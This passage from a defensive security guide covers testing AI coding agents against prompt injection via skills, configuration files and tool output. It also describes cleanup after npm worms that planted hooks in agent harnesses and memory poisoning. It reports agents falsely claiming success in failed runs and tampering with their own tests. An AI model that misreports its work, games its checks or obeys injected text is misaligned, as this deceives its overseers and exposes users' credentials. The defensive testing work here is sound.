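Seven of the ten test one surface, two test two, and CapScope tests three. None tests knowledge and memory, and none compares results with a harness's own security settings on and off. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark does both, but only one of its 23 tasks involves poisoned knowledge, and the false records in it belong to the task, not to the agent's memory of earlier sessions. That kind of memory is therefore still largely untested.

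A tick in such a table can also represent very little testing. The original papers show how much.

CapScope looks like the broadest test. Bouras and colleagues planted text in five places, namely the README, AGENTS.md, skill files, source code and tool output. But they used only one harness and five small Python repair tasks, and ran each combination of task, place and permission scheme only three times.

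Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI* has 35 bug-fixing tasks with planted instructions and 10 clean ones. The instructions appear in issues, code comments and READMEs (10 tasks each) and in configuration files (5 tasks). Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all five attacks in configuration files and Sonnet 4.6 resisted four, so the drop from 100% to 80% reflects a single task. The published scores predate a fix to the scorer's leak detection by five days, so the scorer may have missed some leaks.

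*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested one surface, skills, in more depth, using 23 skills and 202 attack-task pairs. Some of the planted instructions are harmful in any context. Others, such as an instruction to back up files to an outside server, are acceptable if the organisation has approved the server. The researchers ran these under a policy that allowed the action and under one that forbade it, so an agent could not do well by refusing everything. Attacks hidden in a script succeeded more often than attacks written in the skill's main file. The paper's text gives the average gap as more than 30 percentage points, but its table shows gaps of 18 and 9.

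For the booking website, these benchmarks offer some evidence about the model, skills, instruction file and tool descriptions, but almost none about the editor, its extension or the plugin's updates. Even when a benchmark covers the right surface, its result applies to the model and harness that the researchers used, so the developer still has to test the actual environment.

### Designing a test

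A good test environment is a copy that contains nothing worth stealing. Inspect Evals puts unique marker values where real credentials would be, then searches the agent's output and tool calls for them. It blocks the network, so an attempted leak is visible but harmless, but the developer then can't tell whether the harness's own network rules would have stopped the leak. Zhu and colleagues instead let data reach a server they controlled. They also started every run in a fresh container so that one run couldn't affect the next.

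To test the issue tracker, the developer could set up a spare account with one public and one private repository, both containing invented content, and put a marker in the private one. The developer would then ask the agent to sort the public issues, one of which would imitate the published GitHub MCP demonstration. After each run, a separate program would search the public repository for the marker and check whether the agent had sorted the issues correctly.

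The separate program is necessary because agents often report success when they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,879 failed runs in which coding agents had recorded whether they thought they had succeeded, and found that the agents had recorded success in 75.8% of the runs. The models were old and the tasks involved email, payment and shopping apps, so the rate for a current coding harness could be quite different.

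Asking a second model to judge the run didn't reliably detect false successes. Given an agent's recorded actions, the best judge had a 54% chance of rating a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest failure, compared with 50% for guessing. Advani found that the judges took long, complex sequences of actions as a sign that the work was done. A program that checks the public repository for the marker avoids that mistake, but it should run outside the agent's workspace because some agents tamper with their own tests.

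Tests should also check whether the agent completes the legitimate task, because an agent that does very little can appear safe. In CodeIPI, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both resisted 85.7% of the attacks, but GPT-4o completed 73.3% of all tasks and GPT-4o mini only 44.4%. Tasks without an attack can also show whether an agent refuses ordinary work.

A test shows that a protection works only if the attack succeeds when the protection is off. In one of Zhu and colleagues' two denylist tasks, no attack succeeded even with the denylist off, so the clean result with it on is no evidence that the denylist works. In the booking example, the developer should first run the test with a broad token, and trust a clean result with the narrow token only if the marker leaked in that first run.

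Nothing else should change between the two sets of runs. If the developer narrowed the token and updated the harness on the same day, either change could explain an improvement.

Some attacks also need more than one session. *SkillHarm* (2026) describes poisoned skills that seem harmless when an agent first uses them but quietly change their own stored files, causing harm when the agent uses them again. A test that stops after one session in a fresh container would miss this. For skills, the developer should compare the files before and after the first session, then run a second session with the changed copy.

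### How much a clean result proves

Models don't behave identically every time, so the developer has to repeat each test. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* in each independent check. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 40 checks, the limit is about 7.2%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would be quite unlikely, but a rate of 5% or 6% could easily have gone unnoticed. At 7.2% per attempt, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

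The formula requires the number of independent checks, which is often smaller than the total reported. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Codex CLI recorded no successes in 40 checks with network isolation on, and none in 40 with path restriction on. The path restriction checks came from 40 separate runs. The network checks came from only 20 runs, with two checks each, and one blocked connection could prevent both effects that a run checked for. The cautious approach is to count runs, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% per run for network isolation.

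| Independent runs without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63.2% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

With more runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. The first row applies to any single combination in the CapScope experiment, so the experiment's coverage of five places is weaker than it looks.

Even counting runs slightly overstates the evidence. The 20 network runs were ten runs each of two tasks, so they are evidence about those tasks, and the limit could be badly wrong for a third.

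These limits don't cover untested attacks. Schmotz and colleagues found that obviously harmful instructions succeeded in 42.7% of single runs with GPT-5.2-Codex. When they varied the skill, the position of the text and the user's task over several runs, as a real attacker could, 72.2% of the instructions succeeded at least once. The gap is approximate because the two figures come from different sets of instructions. With Claude Opus 4.5, the corresponding figures were almost the same, at 15.9% and 16.7%.

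The developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing some controls without the model. If the narrow token works, GitHub will refuse any request made with it for a private file, whether the developer or the model sends the request. One refused direct request, along with a successful request for a public file, is better evidence about the token than 40 clean runs with an agent. Repeated runs are still necessary for protections that depend on the model's judgement.

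### OWASP's two checklists

A reviewer might prefer to start from a standard list. OWASP has one for MCP servers and one for agent skills, each with ten risks. The *MCP Top 10* is still in beta and pilot testing, and the *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) is at version 0.5. The table sorts the entries from both lists by the grid's four questions, although several could fit in more than one row.

| Question | MCP list | Skills list |
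| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin and version | Supply-chain attacks; unapproved "shadow" servers | Malicious skills; supply-chain compromise; insecure metadata; update drift |
| Reach | Exposed tokens and secrets; permissions that expand over time; weak authentication and authorization | Excessive privileges; weak isolation |
| Behaviour | Tool poisoning; command injection; prompt injection | Unsafe loading of data; poor scanning; reuse on another platform |
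| Links | Context shared too widely between tasks, users or agents | None |
| Outside the grid | Missing logs | Missing governance |

The MCP list is a better guide to credentials and access than the grid, and it has an entry for logs, which the grid lacks. But it has no entry for server-side request forgery, the flaw that Google and four other organisations had to fix in their servers, or for tools that are safe on their own but dangerous in combination.

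The skills list better covers where a component came from and how it changes. It rates malicious skills and supply-chain compromise as critical, and gives a main mitigation for every risk. For malicious skills, the mitigation is signatures and scans by the marketplace. A developer can't add either to a marketplace that lacks them, and a signature shows who published a skill without showing whether it is safe.

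Together, the lists directly address five of the booking website's 13 components: the two MCP servers and the three skills. Hooks and project settings appear in the skills list only as examples of supply-chain compromise. Neither list has an entry for the editor and its extensions, a harness that fails to enforce its own controls, or a model that cheats or writes insecure code when no attacker is involved.

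OWASP also offers a ten-question self-assessment for skills, the *Interactive Risk Assessment Tool*, but advises that its results "should be supplemented with professional security review". Answering the questions could remind a developer of a gap, but wouldn't fill any cell in the behaviour column.

### When to test again

A passed cell describes the environment on the day of the test. When something changes, the developer should set the affected cells back to unknown and repeat their tests.

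| Change | What to test again |
| --- | --- |
| New model version | Prompt injection, and the behaviour of every skill and instruction file that the model interprets |
| Harness or editor update | Project trust, the sandbox, version pins and approval of changed hooks |
| New permissions, or a new route by which calls reach a tool | The affected control, and other ways to reach what it protects |
| New version of a plugin, extension or skill | Its files, hooks, dependencies, reach and behaviour |
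| New owner or publisher | Origin, even if the files look the same |
| New MCP server, or a changed tool list | Links between all the tools in the same session |
| New credential or source of outside text | Every path from a stranger's text to private data or a command |
| Different harness, or a move to unattended runs | Most of the grid |
| Newly published attack, or a fix to the test itself | Any result that depended on the old test |

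An environment needs retesting even after its model improves. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 68.6% of CodeIPI's attacks and Sonnet 4.6 resisted 88.6%, so a developer who upgraded but kept the old result would have overestimated the risk. Harness updates can also undo earlier fixes, as happened when Claude Code's startup Git flaw returned.

The developer won't hear about every change to the model or the issue tracker, so running a small set of tests on both each month is a reasonable substitute for being notified. The developer should keep these tests the same so that results are comparable from month to month, and try new attacks separately.

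## Cleaning up after a compromise

Removing the component that started an attack may not end it. For example, the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace installed programs that kept running after the user removed the extension. Clearing the conversation takes hostile text out of the model's prompt, but it doesn't undo anything the agent or a script wrote to disk, and a stolen password still works.

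### What can survive

| Surviving state | How it can continue the attack | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User and project settings | They can loosen permissions or redirect the harness's requests | Restore a reviewed copy |
| Hooks | The harness runs them again in the next session | Remove them, and find out what added them |
| Editor tasks | The editor can run them when someone opens the folder | Remove them from every project |
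| Skills and plugins | The harness loads them again, with any scripts and hooks | Reinstall a reviewed version |
| Registered tool servers | The harness starts or contacts them again | Delete the entry and revoke the server's token |
| Stored memory | The harness adds a false note to later prompts | Rebuild it from sources the developer trusts |
| Synchronized configuration | Another machine copies the bad settings back | Turn off synchronization until every machine is clean |
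| Background programs and login keys | They work without the harness or the editor | Rebuild the machine |
| Stolen credentials | The attacker uses them from elsewhere | Revoke them |

Attackers have already used several of these. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* describes SANDWORM_MODE, malware in at least 19 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. The malware added hostile MCP servers to the configuration of AI assistants on the victim's machine. SC Media reports that the attack included a prompt injection meant to make agents leak credentials, and that the malware also persisted through Git hooks, which are commands Git runs at certain points. Uninstalling the npm package alone would not have removed the hostile servers or the Git hooks.

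The evidence on stored memory comes from laboratory tests. In a study that Matsuoka cites, hostile documents caused assistants to save false memories, with success rates of up to 99.8% for one model. When an assistant later retrieved such a memory, it took the action the attacker wanted 60 to 89% of the time.

### Mini Shai-Hulud

Mini Shai-Hulud is a campaign that infected software packages in several waves. On 19 May 2026, an attacker who had taken over one npm maintainer's account published malicious versions of about 323 packages, many of them from AntV, a family of charting libraries. Socket counted 639 malicious versions (*Mini Shai-Hulud Hits @antv Ecosystem, 639 Compromised npm Package Versions*, 2026), while Snyk counted 637 (*Mini Shai-Hulud Hits AntV*, 2026). One of the packages was AntV's MCP server, according to OSV's *Malicious code in @antv/mcp-server-antv (npm)* (2026), so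 some developers may have run the malware by installing a tool for their agent.

The reports differ more on timing. Snyk tells developers to look for versions published between 01:39 and 02:18 UTC, but Socket saw malicious versions appear until about 02:56. Developers should therefore check each package's exact version, not just when that version was published.

The malware spread through ordinary code and didn't need a model to read or obey anything. Installing an affected package ran a script that collected credentials and used any stolen npm tokens to publish infected versions of other packages. The script also left startup entries in the settings of Claude Code and Visual Studio Code. Carlsen-Phelan explains in *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* that these entries ran the credential theft again whenever a developer started a session or opened the project, and then searched the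 machine for other projects to add the same entries to. Snyk calls this "AI coding agent hijacking", but the malware used the harness to start itself and didn't manipulate the model.

Carlsen-Phelan says the Claude Code entry ran without a prompt or any visible output. This is expected in a folder the developer had already trusted, because Claude Code doesn't ask for a separate review when a project's hooks change. Carlsen-Phelan also presents this use of agent settings as new in the May wave, but Snyk dates the Claude Code hook to an April wave against packages from the software company SAP.

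Reports conflict on whether the malware worked on developers' own computers. Microsoft (2026) reports that it exits immediately unless it is running on Linux in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automated build service. Snyk describes background programs that the malware installed on both Macs and Linux machines. Both list the same hash for the malicious file, so they examined the same code and at least one account must be wrong or incomplete. Until this is resolved, a developer who installed an affected version should assume that their computer is compromised.

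GitHub removed 640 malicious packages and invalidated 61,274 npm tokens, according to Microsoft. This limited the worm's spread but didn't revoke stolen cloud keys or delete any startup entries.

### The order of response

The table sets out an order of response beside the five steps that Cursor published on 29 October for users of the altered extension.

| Step | Reason | Corresponding step for the altered extension |
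| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Isolate the machine | The attacker loses the connection, and bad settings stop synchronizing | Third, for machines with evidence that the malware ran |
| 2. Preserve logs | Cleaning can destroy the evidence of what the attacker reached | Second, as a search of the records, with no instruction to save a copy |
| 3. Revoke credentials from a clean device | Stolen credentials work anywhere, and an infected machine could capture the new ones | Fifth, from a trusted system |
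| 4. Rebuild settings from a known copy | Deleting only the known malicious files can miss others | Fourth, with removal scripts and advice to consider a rebuild |
| 5. Check other repositories | The malware or a thief may have changed them too | None |
| 6. Reconnect tools | Each tool gives anything that survived new access | None |

Cursor's first step is to check for the attacker's login key and treat the machine as "not impacted" if the key is missing. But a compromised machine could also lack the key, for example because the attempt to add it failed. The search of installation records in the second step is a better test. Searching before isolating makes sense for a company that has to find the affected machines among hundreds, but a developer who already has evidence of an infection should isolate the machine first.

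#### When to revoke credentials

Cursor puts replacing credentials last in its cleanup steps. This was defensible in that case because the extension collected the names of environment variables but not their values, and the attacker's server was already offline. Mini Shai-Hulud took the credentials themselves, so any delay gave the attacker more time to use them. It also encrypted what it sent, so victims can't use the data it left behind to find out what it stole, and they have to replace every credential the machine could reach.

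If a cleanup misses a single credential, an attacker can still use it. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes what happened after malware from an earlier wave ran on the company's build machines on 11 May. The company replaced the credentials it believed the malware had exposed, but missed one. About two and a half days later, an attacker used it to make a first malicious change, then copied all of the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which the company didn't pay.

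Revoking a stolen token can trigger further damage. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* describes a program from the 11 May wave that checked roughly every minute whether GitHub had revoked the token and, if so, deleted the user's home folder. Snyk found a similar monitor in the AntV wave and advises removing the malware's background programs before revoking anything.

Disconnecting the machine isn't always safe either. Matsuoka describes Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm from November 2025 that could shred the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen. Cutting the network connection could in principle trigger the shredding.

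If the malware may be destructive, shutting the machine down is therefore the best way to isolate it. The developer can then revoke credentials immediately from another device, and an investigator can copy the disk without starting the infected system. Shutting down erases anything held only in working memory, which may include useful evidence. If the machine is virtual, suspending it instead preserves the memory as well. Nobody should start the old system normally afterwards, because a surviving program could then detect that the token no longer works.

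Some credentials take longer to replace. The 11 May wave reached two OpenAI employees' devices, and the repositories those employees could access contained the certificates that identify the company's applications as genuine. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the company blocked Apple's approval of new software signed with the old certificate. It waited until 12 June to revoke the certificate fully, because revoking it sooner could have stopped Mac users from installing its applications or opening them for the first time.

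#### Rebuilding and reconnecting

A removal script deletes only what its author knew about. Cursor's scripts report an error if any of the listed items remain, but they can't detect anything an attacker added later through the backdoor. Rebuilding from a known copy avoids this problem if the copy is clean, but a valid signature doesn't prove that it is. Snyk explains that the malware could obtain genuine proof of origin for infected packages, because such proof shows which build system produced a package, not whether an attacker controlled that system.

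The check of other repositories should include every repository that a stolen token could change, even those never opened on the infected machine. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a worm that added the same six files to five repositories in 49 seconds, in commits that looked like routine dependency updates. Anyone who then pulled the code would have received the startup entries. If the booking website's settings file had been changed this way, the developer's colleagues would need to check their machines too.

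Developers should reconnect tools one at a time. Grafana Labs froze non-critical code changes and reopened each repository only after fully reviewing it and switching it to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. Matsuoka similarly recommends testing the rebuilt system before gradually restoring its network and messaging access. The booking developer could start with the documentation search, which needs no private credentials, and reconnect the issue tracker later with a new token that has fewer permissions.

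### Finding out which component acted

Investigators need to know whether the model, a hook or an extension caused the damage so they can repair the right component. Microsoft's searches for the AntV malware use the operating system's records of programs started, files changed and network connections opened. Many of these records name the program that started the action. The harness may keep a separate record of the session, with the model's messages and tool calls.

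| What acted | Session record | Operating system's records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | A tool call that matches the action | The harness started the command |
| Hook | No matching tool call, or one that only triggered the hook | The harness started the hook's command |
| Editor extension | Usually nothing | The editor, or a program it started, made the change |
| Local MCP server | A call and its result, if the model used a tool | The server's process opened the file or connection |
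| Malicious package | Perhaps a request to install the project's packages | The package manager started the script |

A command requested by the model and one run by a hook can look the same in the operating system's records, because the harness starts both. To tell them apart, the investigator has to match the time and exact command against the session record. File records may also show which program wrote a hook into the settings. Harnesses differ in what they record, so a team should run a harmless hook and a harmless tool call in advance to see how each appears.

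If the model runs a script, the session record may contain the command and its output but not the files the script opened. It also may not show who started the agent. In the August 2025 attack on Nx, a set of tools for building software, malware tried to use the victims' coding agents to search for sensitive files. According to Matsuoka, neither the models nor their instructions had a backdoor. In the session record alone, such a search could have looked like the user's request, while the operating system's records could show that the malware had launched the agent.

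Operating system records have gaps too, because they cover only the machine they come from. Matsuoka cites ShadowLeak, a demonstration in which a hostile email led ChatGPT's research agent to send out private data. The agent sent it from OpenAI's servers, so the transfer might not have appeared in any record on the user's computer. An investigator needs the provider's logs in a case like this, or when a remote tool server is involved.

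None of these records reliably shows why the model acted, because a temporary prompt injection can lead to the same tool calls as a backdoor or a poisoned memory. To tell these causes apart, the investigator needs the prompt, the memory and the exact versions of the model, skills and settings from that session.

The attacker may also delete evidence. Snyk reports that the build job Mini Shai-Hulud added to victims' repositories copied their secrets and then erased the record of its own run. Matsuoka therefore recommends storing logs where the agent can't reach them and nobody can rewrite them. The logs also need to go back far enough. Microsoft's search tool covers up to 30 days of raw data, so if an attack stays dormant for two months, the record of how it arrived could be gone by the time it becomes active.

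### Backups that restore the attack

A backup from the day before the discovery may already contain the malicious change. The altered Paperclip skills, for example, were available for three weeks before anyone noticed. A developer who installed one on the first day and kept each daily backup for two weeks would have had no clean copy left. The backup used for recovery has to predate the compromise, and the logs may be the only way to find out when the compromise happened.

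Matsuoka argues that even a clean backup isn't enough if the surrounding systems still contain the malicious state. A restored laptop could download the bad settings again from a synchronized account, or an agent could reload a false note from shared memory. Stolen credentials would also still work. He advises rebuilding each kind of state separately, from a protected source, and keeping restored machines from synchronizing with unchecked ones. He derives this from a model of possible attacks, not from a recorded case of a contaminated backup. But Mini Shai-Hulud copied startup entries between projects, which shows that reinfection is a practical concern.

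For the booking website, the developer can restore the project's settings and instruction files from the last reviewed commit and reinstall the plugin from their saved copy of the reviewed version. The personal settings and the commit-message skill need a separate backup because they are in the home folder, not the project. The developer can restore documents and other data from a more recent backup, as long as they don't restore the harness's and editor's configuration with them.

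Stored memory is harder to restore selectively. Matsuoka recommends rebuilding it from records of where each entry came from, instead of restoring the whole database. If the harness doesn't keep such records, the developer should delete the memory, even though the agent will then have to relearn some facts about the project.

Backups need protection from the agent. Matsuoka recommends keeping backup credentials away from ordinary agents, preventing agents from shortening the retention period, and storing at least one copy offline or under separate administration. A worm that deletes the home folder would also delete a backup stored there, and one that has stolen the developer's cloud keys could delete an online backup.
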